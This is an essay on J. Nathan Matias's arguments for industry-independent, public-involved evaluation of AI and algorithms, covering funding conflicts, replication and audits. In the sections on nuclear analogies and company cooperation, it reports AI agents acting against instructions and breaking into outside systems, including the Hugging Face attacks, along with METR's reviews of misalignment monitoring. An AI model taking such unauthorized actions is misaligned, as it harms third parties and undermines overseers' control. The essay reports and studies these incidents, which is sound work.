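# J. Nathan Matias on independent, public-interest evaluation of AI and algorithms

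## Who is J. Nathan Matias, and where does he stand in the debate over AI safety?

J. Nathan Matias is a Guatemalan-American computer scientist and social scientist at Cornell University who studies how algorithms and AI systems affect the people who live with them. He argues that society cannot leave this research to the companies that sell the systems, because a company that funds research or controls access to the data can shape what researchers find. He wants researchers outside the industry to do this work together with the public. This sets him against the companies, and it has also made him suspicious of the well-funded experts who warn that future AI may cause a catastrophe. That suspicion is less common among people who worry about AI.

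According to *About J. Nathan Matias*, Matias studied English and postcolonial literature, worked for technology start-ups whose products reached hundreds of millions of phones, and helped start several education and journalism charities before his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is now an associate professor of communication, with fellowships at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute and at Duquesne University for 2026–27. He founded the Citizens and Technology Lab (CAT Lab), a research group at Cornell that runs studies with communities on Reddit, Wikipedia and Twitter.

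Matias and John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, which funds CAT Lab, describe one of the lab's early studies in a published exchange. In 2016, the lab worked with the 1,200 or so volunteers who run r/science, a very large science forum on Reddit. The researchers ran a field experiment independently of Reddit, using software they wrote themselves. The volunteers' ideas reduced harassment by eight percentage points and broadened the range of people who took part.

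On his website, Matias tells journalists that "I maintain independence from the technology industry", and gives the integrity of his public voice as the reason. His rule does not assume that company money always spoils research. In *Bridging Adaptive Algorithms and the Public Good*, a 2023 Human Centered interview with the journalist John Markoff, he credited the industry with funding generations of scholars. He also worried about influence, and that people who distrust a company will distrust findings it paid for. He and the researcher Avriel Epps are harsher about small company grants that look responsible but cannot produce answers, which they call "grantwashing".

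Independent research is research on a technology by people who are not paid or directed by the companies that sell it. Matias often calls it "industry-independent". CAT Lab's *Sustainably Managing Risks and Threats to Independent Research on Technology and Society* counts academics, journalists, civil society groups and ordinary citizens among the people who do it. Much of their work consists of AI audits, which systematically test how a system behaves to find out whether it causes a specified problem. Matias gave Markoff the example of Perspective, a filter for online comments from a think tank inside Google's parent company. Researchers who audited it found that it missed racist comments and labelled the ordinary speech of Black Americans as racist.

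Many of the systems that interest Matias are adaptive algorithms, such as those that rank news or recommend videos. They are harder to test than a filter because their output changes in response to what users do. As Matias described it, a company turns its business priorities into measurements, such as advertising revenue or the number of users who stay, and picks a few of them. The system tries different actions and repeats those that raise the chosen numbers. He compared this to the mathematics of oil drilling, where some effort goes into exploring and the rest into exploiting the best site found. Users and the algorithm react to each other, forming a feedback loop that neither controls. Any harm the company does not measure, such as damage to someone's mental health, is left out of the calculation.

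Companies can monitor their own systems but have a limited view of people's lives. To fill that gap, Matias turns to participatory science, in which members of the public help choose questions, collect data or interpret results. He compares this to people along a river who cannot stop the pollution upstream but can test the water and warn each other. In one such project, he tracked from outside the company which discussions Reddit promoted, found that promotion was associated with higher rates of harassment, and began work on a model to warn communities early.

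### From food inspection to algorithms

Matias took his model for this work from public health. In 2016 he published "A Toxic Web: What the Victorians can teach us about online abuse" in *The Guardian*. According to his summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *readings on what tech governance can learn from public health*, he reviewed the research on online harassment and used the history of food and drug regulation to imagine a role for science in governing technology, both to prevent harm and to help people flourish. That history offers a parallel, since Victorian shoppers could seldom tell whether a grocer had adulterated their food and could not expect the grocer to tell them.

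He has gone back to that history several times. He described CAT Lab to Palfrey as an heir of the community scientists who pioneered food safety, and he cited the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* for the view that evidence-based governance of medicine has greatly improved health over the past century. He told Markoff that in the late nineteenth century the land-grant system, which supported American state universities, funded part of the country's food-safety testing.

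His essay "To Hold Tech Accountable, Look to Public Health", published in *WIRED* in 2023, is more guarded. It came out of a summer at the Knight Institute and his work co-founding the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a nonprofit that defends independent researchers. He still took public health as a model. But he wrote, as a Guatemalan American with a respiratory disability, that the health system is failing people of colour much as the technology industry has failed society, and that a movement to govern technology could repeat those failures. The more than 85 sources he lists for the essay include Susan Reverby's history of a US Public Health Service doctor's syphilis inoculations in Guatemala in the 1940s, a study of racial differences in the oxygen that intensive-care patients received, and several papers against "parachute science", in which outside researchers collect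 data from a community and leave with it. For further reading, he recommends a review of the history and effectiveness of community health workers.

The warning matters for evaluating AI because, as Matias told Markoff, a product can be good for people on average and still seriously harm some of them. A tester who looks only at the average will miss that harm, so CAT Lab starts with particular communities.

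The comparison with food is better as a precedent for institutions than for methods. Public health offers the example of testers who don't work for the seller, but algorithms are harder to test than food. A chemist who finds lead in one sweet can expect to find it in the rest of the batch, whereas an adaptive algorithm may behave differently next week because its users have. Matias concedes the difficulty. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks alleged that YouTube's algorithms had promoted ISIS recruitment videos. Asked whether YouTube could have anticipated or prevented such a thing, Matias answered that "we don't really have the science to do that", and he estimated that building that science would take ten to twenty years.

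### The nuclear comparison

Matias's essay *Strange Stability* (August 2026) draws on a precedent from the Cold War. It responds to a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, about American scientists and nuclear weapons. As Matias retells it, experts at universities and think tanks gained money and power by advising the government, campaigning in public for arms control and working in private for weapons-makers. They could combine these roles under what Wilson calls a "doctrine of development without deployment", which allowed a scientist to oppose fielding a weapon and still take money to develop it.

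Matias's best example is that of the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who sent *Scientific American* a draft supporting a missile-defence weapon. The editors steered them so firmly that the published article opposed the weapon. A later generation of scientists saw the pair as models of the independent, public-spirited nuclear expert. According to Wilson, these scientists did not know that Bethe and Garwin had contracts with weapons-makers at the time.

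Matias draws lessons for AI from this history, with the caveat that he is not a historian of science. Nuclear strategists argued over "stability", a term that could mean whatever the speaker needed, and he suggests that "safety" and "alignment" (roughly, making AI systems do what people intend) might be used the same way now. If industry insiders define the words, they can steer public debate and government policy. This concern has some merit, but the problem is not confined to industry. Matias's own biography describes work for "a safer, fairer, more understanding Internet", where "safer" is no more precise than in a company's press release. A vague word can also apply clearly to some failures, as when an AI agent breaks into another firm's computers, which is a failure of safety by anyone's definition.

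He also advises readers to ask how an insider got inside knowledge, and who benefits from the claims. In Wilson's account, even conflict-of-interest rules ended up protecting the experts from scrutiny. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made a similar charge about AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's independence rules overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman's evidence is closer to the documentary evidence that Wilson has for the physicists. Matias does not make this argument himself and has only a suspicion about AI's leading figures. He "wonders" whether they are trying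 to re-create something like the military-industrial complex, with the job security that comes with it.

This suspicion applies most to warnings about the future. Matias draws on Commander Michael Axel's review of Wilson's book for the US Naval Institute, which argues that nuclear weapons are used so rarely that policymakers have little experience with them and must rely on experts' forecasts, giving the forecasters unusual influence. Matias thinks AI is different because it is already in wide use and people can examine its effects now. Experts who direct attention to speculative harms therefore draw it away from visible ones. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that talk of apocalypse leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

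In Matias's view, people who argue about AI research are also competing for funding and power. He acknowledges that when he and his colleagues call for independent evaluation, they too are making "a financial argument grounded in the economics of anti-corruption". He gives this as one reason he co-wrote the book *Auditing AI*. Two weeks after the essay, Matias (2026) recommended a *New York Times* article warning that public debate will suffer if the AI industry funds social science while the National Science Foundation does not.

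### Does it matter who gains from a forecast?

Matias does not set out his suspicion as a formal argument, but it is easier to assess in steps:

1. Prominent scientists and executives warn that future AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. They gain money and influence if the public believes them.
3. So the public has reason to discount the warning.
4. So evaluation should concentrate on systems already in use.

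The trouble begins at step 3, which is true in a weak sense and false in a strong one. By the ordinary rule of probability, a warning should shift a listener's odds that the danger is real by the ratio

P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not).

Suppose an executive who profits from alarm would sound it nine times in ten whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the warning gives the listener no reason to think the danger more likely or less likely. Only other evidence can change the odds. The contracts of Wilson's own physicists, for example, had no bearing on whether a missile defence would work, and the warheads of 1968 could destroy cities no matter who paid the people describing them.

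People's interests can also lead them to dismiss the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, addressed an open letter to fellow researchers in October 2026. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. Anyone who applies Matias's test to people who warn about AI must apply it equally to those who offer reassurance.

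Some people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have also given up a good deal to do so. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and insisted in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that insiders' fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, fears that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person, and left to join METR, which evaluates the safety of companies' systems. Matias could fairly reply that sincere people can be wrong, and that he has already listed whistleblowers among the figures who sometimes go on profiting from an industry they mildly criticise. Still, a desire for job security does not easily explain two resignations.

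Step 4 has held up less well, because part of the forecast came true in the summer of 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes company experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Benton puts the number of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack in the hundreds. None of this proves that extinction is likely, but it makes AI agents acting against instructions an observed harm rather than a speculative one. The incidents also happened during development and testing, before the companies had released the models, so no member of the public could have logged them on a phone. Outside researchers would have needed to be inside the laboratory. In other cases, Matias does not insist on waiting for proof. He and the psychologist Amy Orben have proposed "minimum viable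 evidence", a threshold for testing remedies before the science is complete.

Bengio distrusts the companies about as much as Matias does. In his letter, he writes that their safety work sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model, and that the chief executives do not act like people who believe their own warnings. In September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions. By November, in Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he was criticising the lack of independent oversight and calling humanity a guinea pig. Matias had said much the same to Markoff in 2023, after visiting an old oil well in Kern County, California, where the ground is still black a century later because drillers knew how to sink wells before they knew how to prevent spills.

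So the two men agree that companies should not judge the safety of their own products, and that releasing what nobody can yet control is reckless. They read nuclear history very differently, however. In BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) Bengio asks for guardrails like nuclear arms controls, and in his letter he mourns the American plan of 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, which a race between states defeated. For Matias, arms control is where the compromised experts made their reputations. (Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, would have policymakers distrust nuclear analogies for AI altogether.)

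Matias and Bengio also look to different people for a remedy. Matias would start with the public and the harms people already face. Bengio asks safety-minded researchers to leave the companies, and he has founded LawZero, a nonprofit with more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany, to build AI that is safe by design. Matias lists Cold War habits that he sees again in AI, and near the top is the claim that only more research and development of dangerous systems can protect society. Bengio would answer that LawZero has no shareholders and that its systems will respect human safety instructions. LawZero's lack of shareholders is a matter of record, but the claim about its systems comes from their developer, and by Matias's principles someone else should test it.

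## Why does he think industry-controlled research cannot settle whether AI is safe?

Matias has three reasons for distrusting research that technology companies pay for or control. Company money makes findings hard to believe, companies decide whether anyone can check the findings, and companies influence which questions scientists study. Each reason could hold without the others, and he argues some more forcefully than others. Together they make a good case that industry research alone is not enough to establish that an AI system is safe, though they do not show that such research is worthless.

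Matias has argued since at least 2020 that industry ties can make research harder to believe. *Why We Need Industry-Independent Research on Tech & Society* (Matias, 2020) begins with a controversial study that encouraged people to keep eating as much red meat as they liked. The researchers had not mentioned that the beef industry funded the lead author, and the journal later issued a correction. Even if the science was sound, Matias wrote, "it's now much harder to believe the authors' claims". He asked whether research on technology had reached the same point, since most Americans did not trust technology companies to do the right thing most of the time.

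Matias's argument is about whether readers have reason to trust industry-controlled research, and in that form it is hard to dispute. The public needs safety research to settle a question, and a study that much of the public has reason to discount will not do that, even if its measurements are correct.

Concealment did part of the damage in the beef case, and technology research also has a poor record on disclosure. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received its awards or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company as a funder. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since a scientist may write several papers or none. The group also found academics who failed to declare their industry ties, and some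 who disclosed the money but declared that they had no competing interests. They guess that these scientists honestly thought the ties didn't matter.

### Who can check the results?

Matias's claims about access are his best supported, because he and his colleagues have measured the problem. In *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* (2026), Matias, Waldrip and Lazer examined whether another team could repeat the computational social science studies of technology platforms published in three general scientific journals. (Computational social science uses large digital records to study how people behave.) Only 26% of the studies could be repeated. Another 34% relied on special arrangements with companies, which nobody can reproduce without the company's permission. Studies were much easier to repeat if the researchers had collected publicly visible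 pages with their own software, worked with nonprofit platforms, or used an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a platform lets outside programs request data.

These figures measure whether anyone could repeat a study, and a result that nobody can repeat may still be true. Companies are also not to blame for every study that could not be repeated. If both percentages describe the same set of papers, about 40% were impossible to repeat for some reason other than a special arrangement. Companies caused some of those failures too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used widely, and how X ended affordable access for academics. But scientists also document their methods badly, and privacy law limits what they may share. Opening the companies' records would not solve either problem. *From Guidelines to Practice*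 (2026) cites reviews in which only about 6.1% of published work made its data available or citable.

Commercial language models raise a similar difficulty, because the company can change a model while researchers are studying it. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that Matias co-wrote, urges psychologists who use such models as research instruments to prefer open models and to standardise how they report their methods. One group of researchers, writing in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, could not reproduce their own initial results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had altered the model in the meantime. Outside safety testers face the same problem. If a fault that appeared in March has gone by June, a tester may be unable to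 tell whether the company fixed it or the March test was wrong.

A company can also shut researchers out. Facebook did this in August 2021, when it cut off the accounts and data access of Laura Edelson's research group at New York University. The Coalition for Independent Tech Research (2022) credits the episode with inspiring its formation. Researchers whom a company lets in may fare little better. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that scientists in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data, published several papers, and only then learned that a large share of users was missing. Nobody has shown that Meta did this on purpose, but the scientists had no second source to check the data against, so the omission did as much harm as if it had been deliberate.

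### Who chooses the questions?

Matias argues more loosely about research agendas. His paper with Waldrip and Lazer refers to commercial forces that determine the "direction" of science as well as its reliability, but it measures only whether studies can be repeated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give most of the reasoning about agendas, in work he did not co-write.

Their central idea is "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. Suppose 100 laboratories study a social media platform, and each publishes one paper a year. Half run short experiments, in which people give up the platform for a few weeks, and half follow people for years. If the harm builds up slowly, the short experiments will tend to miss it. A company then funds 20 of the laboratories that run short experiments, which lets each of them publish three papers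 a year. Short experiments now account for 90 of the 140 papers, or 64%, up from half, even though every scientist has been honest and the company has not interfered with any results.

Scientists can also bias a study's conclusions through their choice of statistical standard. The usual standard is based on the p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1 when they measured the platform's benefits for well-being. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, used a stricter standard. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant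 effect. The correction was good practice, since running many tests makes chance findings likely. The complaint is that benefits did not have to meet the same standard. These were different studies by different teams, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide a harm.

A company that controls the data can also limit which questions researchers study. Under an arrangement between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four laboratories receive data about teenage users but are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that material "adjacent" to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Under the arrangement's terms, the four laboratories could do flawless work without discovering this difference.

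Companies now also fund policy research. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that OpenAI would give 14 projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. The recipients range from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the Progressive Policy Institute. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI invites them to challenge its assumptions. They may well do so, but OpenAI wrote the call they are answering and picked its themes.

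### OpenAI's mental-health grants

Matias and Epps (2025) combined all three arguments in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, a December article attacking a fund for research on AI and mental health that OpenAI had announced that month. A week before the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

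The fund was small. OpenAI (2025) offered $5,000 to $100,000 per project and up to $2 million in total. Matias and Epps compare this with the US National Institute of Mental Health, whose median research project grant in 2024 was $642,918. OpenAI's largest grant comes to less than a sixth of that, and the entire fund would pay for about three such grants:

$2,000,000 / $642,918 ≈ 3.1

They argue that good research on mental-health harms takes a series of studies with large samples, access to patients, and support for at-risk participants. OpenAI was also withholding the most helpful data, its records of how its systems behave and how people use them. The company's researchers have reportedly worked out how to identify users who may be in distress. OpenAI may therefore be able to count these users, while a scientist with a $100,000 grant would have to recruit participants to estimate how many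 there are.

Matias and Epps object even to small research gifts because they think underfunded studies do damage. They argue that such studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results", which add to doubt that benefits the companies and leave other scientists to clear up the misconceptions. Suppose that using a chatbot raises the share of people who have a mental-health crisis in a given year from 1% to 1.5%. Across hundreds of millions of users, that would be a catastrophe. A study would need about 7,700 users and as many non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. With 500 people in each group, it would miss the difference about nine times in ten, and a company could then quote the researchers' truthful report that they found no significant effect.

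Scientists who take the money also lose the trust of people they need to talk to. In their own research, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame a technology company for a death refuse to speak to any scientist who takes its money. They don't say how many families refused, but the reaction is easy to understand. It can also deprive a study of evidence, since a family may have the dead person's phone. A court or legislature may later question the integrity of a scientist who took the money. Matias and Epps call this "a pretty good deal for tech firms" at as little as $5,000 a scientist.

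Matias and Epps cite Meta as a precedent. In 2019 it announced grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying Instagram, safety and well-being, and the $300,000 total was less than half of one median federal grant. According to a District of Columbia court ruling they quote, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing internal researchers to amend their work to limit the company's liability. This is strong evidence about what happened inside Meta but weaker evidence about grants, because the article never reports what the six scientists found. One example is also not enough to support the claim that the "playbook works every time."

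"Inevitably" is too strong as well. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI asked for things like datasets, scoring guides, and research on slang that its safety filters might miss. A capable team can produce a useful list of slang for $50,000. OpenAI presented the grants as support for its own safety work and the wider field, which is a more modest aim than finding out whether ChatGPT drives people to suicide.

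That modesty is a reason for concern. OpenAI suggested nine topics, and none covers how often chatbot use brings on a crisis. Applicants could propose other subjects, but a panel of OpenAI's researchers and experts chose the winners. Matias and Epps do not discuss this. They credit the company with "good ideas" and object to the amount of money and the missing data, although the list of topics may be the best evidence in this case that companies steer research.

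In January 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 entries and said it had notified the winners, but it did not name them. Published results from the fund are still hard to find, but ten months is a short time in mental-health research, so this is weak evidence either way. There is some evidence that OpenAI's money does not silence researchers. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines these harms using 185 reports, and two of its researchers declare that they have separate OpenAI funding for mental-health research and that the company had no role in the study. However, they had to disclose that funding, and a bereaved parent might stop reading on seeing the disclosure.

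OpenAI's next fund addresses Matias and Epps's complaint about grant size, but not their complaint about data. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), OpenAI offered $5 million in grants of up to $1 million, well above the federal median, for studies of AI's effects on teenagers' lives. The judging criteria include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favour AI providers, and how well it complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. Grantees must send the company a final report but need not publish anything, and OpenAI does not promise them access to usage records.

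### When a company cooperates

The case for industry research is that companies have data outsiders lack. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. No university could do that without the company's help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this argument and reject an "absolute firewall" between industry and academia, because collaboration gives scientists data they could not otherwise get and gets their ideas into real products.

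The same episode shows why a company benefits from having someone to answer to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. METR did not discover it, but Anthropic might not have found it if METR had not been waiting for the files.

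METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a harder test of Matias's position, because it was critical and Anthropic cooperated with it. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

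Anthropic set the terms of this work. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and the company could have removed any passage or stopped publication. It removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. A company can therefore hold a veto over a review and still let a damaging one through, which is evidence against the view that cooperation always produces flattering reviews.

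It does not resolve Matias's worry, however. The independent rapporteur on Meta's election research described that project as "independence by permission", and the phrase fits METR's review too. Anthropic allowed this review to appear, but readers cannot know what it would do with a worse result, or what another company would do. The review's findings also give some support to both sides. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who refused all cooperation would therefore have been too reassured, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants evaluators to keep their distance from companies. But the public was in the same position as that outsider, because Anthropic had chosen what to publish.

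The terms have since improved. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. METR used this access to assess how far AI was speeding up research at the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

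According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic's reason may be good, since speeding up rival laboratories could make everyone less safe. But other scientists cannot check METR's reasoning against the evidence. They have to take METR's word for it, which is better than taking Anthropic's but falls short of the replication that Matias, Waldrip and Lazer looked for in their three journals.

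## Who should evaluate AI instead, by what methods and with what money?

Matias's call for outside researchers to work with the public is partly a scientific argument. Matias (2023) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together*, that society cannot govern adaptive algorithms without a new science of how people and algorithms behave collectively. People and algorithms keep changing each other, so a test of the software alone can miss the harm.

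Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, give the example of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, software that directed police towards particular people. As they describe it, the loop had four steps:

1. Officers went on patrol and recorded whom they met.
2. The software took in the records and moved people with more police contact up the list.
3. Officers followed the list, so they spent more time on those people and their neighbourhoods.
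4. The extra attention produced more recorded contacts, which went back into the software.

A simplified case shows how this can go wrong even if the software works perfectly. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but police begin by sending 60 of every 100 patrols to the first, and every patrol records one contact. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to contacts, the first district will keep getting 60% of them, and the records will seem to justify it. If the software favours the district with more contacts more strongly, by assigning patrols in proportion to the square of the contacts, the first district's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A tester who compared the software with the police records would find no error in either case.

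Matias and Wright conclude that adaptive algorithms "cannot be tested for bias" because they work like a mirror. This is too strong, since their own review cites research showing that ride-hailing algorithms charged higher fares in non-white neighbourhoods, which is a finding of bias in an adaptive system. They are more convincing when they say that Chicago would be no better off if it overpoliced white neighbourhoods too. A bias test can reveal a disparity without identifying what the city should change.

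Changing the software may not help either. In 2012, after pressure from mental-health advocates, Instagram restricted searches for material on self-harm and eating disorders. The people promoting that material adapted, and it became more popular. Companies can use this unpredictability as a defence. Nick Clegg, then a Facebook executive, argued that the company was less responsible for its algorithms' behaviour because they respond to unpredictable people.

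### An experiment on Reddit

Matias (2023) tested one of these loops in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, a field experiment with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a Reddit forum that then had more than 14 million subscribers. The moderators listed news sites, mostly British tabloids, that readers often reported as inaccurate. Matias wanted to know what would happen if readers fact-checked those sites' articles. He and the moderators suspected that fact-checking might backfire, because Reddit's algorithm could treat a burst of comments as a sign of popularity and show the article to more people.

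His software randomly assigned each new discussion of an article from these sites to one of three groups. In one group, a message at the top asked readers to post links to further evidence. In another, the message also suggested voting down unreliable articles. The control group got no message. Every four minutes, the software recorded each article's vote score and, later in the study, its place among the forum's top 300. The analysis covers 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017.

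The messages changed what readers did. Matias estimated that the fact-checking request would add about 27 comments with links a day in a forum where articles from these sites drew 494 comments a day. The effect on the algorithm is less certain. His preregistered test found no clear effect on ranking. He then ran an exploratory analysis that adjusted for articles in the experiment competing with each other in the ranking. It suggested that the fact-checking message pushed articles down by as much as 25 places, enough to remove them from most readers' first screen.

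That figure needs some caution because Matias had ranking data for only 516 articles, and 25 places is the largest of 105 estimated effects, one for each four-minute interval. The explanation is also incomplete. Both messages lowered articles' vote scores, which probably fed into the ranking, yet the message that asked for downvotes had no detectable effect on rank, possibly because the sample was too small. Matias could not see individual votes or the workings of the live algorithm, and he warns that the result may not hold on other platforms or after a redesign.

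Even so, the experiment shows that outsiders can gather causal evidence about a live algorithm. Random assignment let Matias separate the effect of the messages from everything else that happened to the articles, without using Reddit's internal records. The community's moderators contributed the list of sites and a good hypothesis, but the data did not support the hypothesis. If Matias had only asked experienced users what fact-checking would do, he would probably have got the wrong answer.

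He still depended on Reddit for data, which his software collected through the company's API. Reddit could have cut off that access or charged for it. Lukito, Matias and Gilbert (2023), in *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters*, reported that Twitter had begun charging at least $42,000 a month for API access. Instead of using an API, researchers can copy web pages automatically, reuse data others have collected, or ask people to donate their own. Copying carries legal and privacy risks, reuse raises questions about consent, and finding enough donors is expensive.

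Researchers who work without a company's permission must still consider whether the public consents. A university ethics committee waived individual consent for the Reddit study, so Matias also sought the community's consent, but millions of readers could not each agree to take part. Lukito and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, as a warning about careless access to data. They also oppose making university ethics boards the only gatekeepers, since that would shut out journalists and citizen scientists.

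### What an audit involves

*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, April 2026), which Matias wrote with ten co-authors, explains evaluation to non-specialists. Co-author Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist, describes the method in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026). AI auditors usually cannot demand a company's books, as financial auditors usually can, so they feed a system many inputs, measure the outputs, and infer how the system behaves and whom it affects. The approach descends from 1960s studies in which social scientists checked whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws.

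One of the book's examples is SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were missing from the results travel agents saw. They compiled data on the search results to check whether the system was favouring its owner, and found a pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. According to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book by Cathy Davidson, American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". The Board eventually banned what it called "display bias".

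The SABRE audit led to a remedy, but it fits Matias's model imperfectly because the auditors were competitors who were losing money. They had as much reason to find bias as American Airlines had to deny it. Their evidence was persuasive because a regulator could investigate it and question the company. The case suggests that an interested party can produce a sound audit if others can check it, which is also true of research by AI companies.

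Metaxa's laboratory recently used the method to test chatbots on abortion law. The researchers compiled each US state's law, asked chatbots thousands of questions that real people might ask, and compared the answers with the law. Average accuracy was about 78%, but it ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was generally lower in states with more restrictions. Metaxa estimates that more than 1.3 million pregnant people could be getting wrong information at any given time, though the audit did not count how many of them had asked a chatbot.

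### What affected people can add

Matias thinks the public can help auditors learn what to look for. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025, *PNAS*) offers guidance on involving people with direct experience of a system in the design, data collection and interpretation of evaluations. Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights abuses.

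HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* summarises five areas where the paper says such people can help. The first is "equipoise", in which people who disagree commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. Another is choosing measurements. A hospital might judge an AI system by whether it lowers the cost of care, but costs also fall when sick patients stop seeing a doctor, and patients may notice this before an engineer does. The other three are explaining why a system produces its outputs, correcting researchers' inferences from skewed data, and interpreting the findings.

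In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price describes an analysis of complaints against Chicago police officers. For years, the police published only their own summaries of these complaints. In 2020, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, a federal judge ordered the release of the complaints themselves. Hundreds of volunteers read and categorised them in groups. Tarak Shah of HRDAG and trina reynolds-tyler of the Invisible Institute used the volunteers' categories to train a machine-learning model to sort the larger collection. They found that the police had often played down serious allegations. Incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape could appear in the official summaries as something like an improper search.

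The volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had not responded to missing-person reports. That observation led to a separate investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize. A programmer working from the police department's categories would have had no reason to look for either problem.

In this case, however, the researchers used AI to evaluate the police department's record-keeping. HRDAG's work with the American Civil Liberties Union is closer to the paper's subject. They found that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an AI system used in child welfare in Pennsylvania, was unfairly labelling certain families "high risk". Price's title, *The Data are Clear*, also overstates the evidence. A collection of successful projects, several of them the paper's own, shows that public involvement can improve an evaluation. To find out how often it does, someone would have to give the same evaluation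 to teams with and without public involvement and compare their results.

One objection is that people who volunteer or complain are unlike everyone else. This is a serious problem if researchers use complaints to measure how common a harm is. Suppose police mistreat 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 30% complain in the first but only 10% in the second, where people are more afraid of the police. The first district will look three times as bad. But even an atypical complaint can show that the police filed an alleged rape under the wrong heading.

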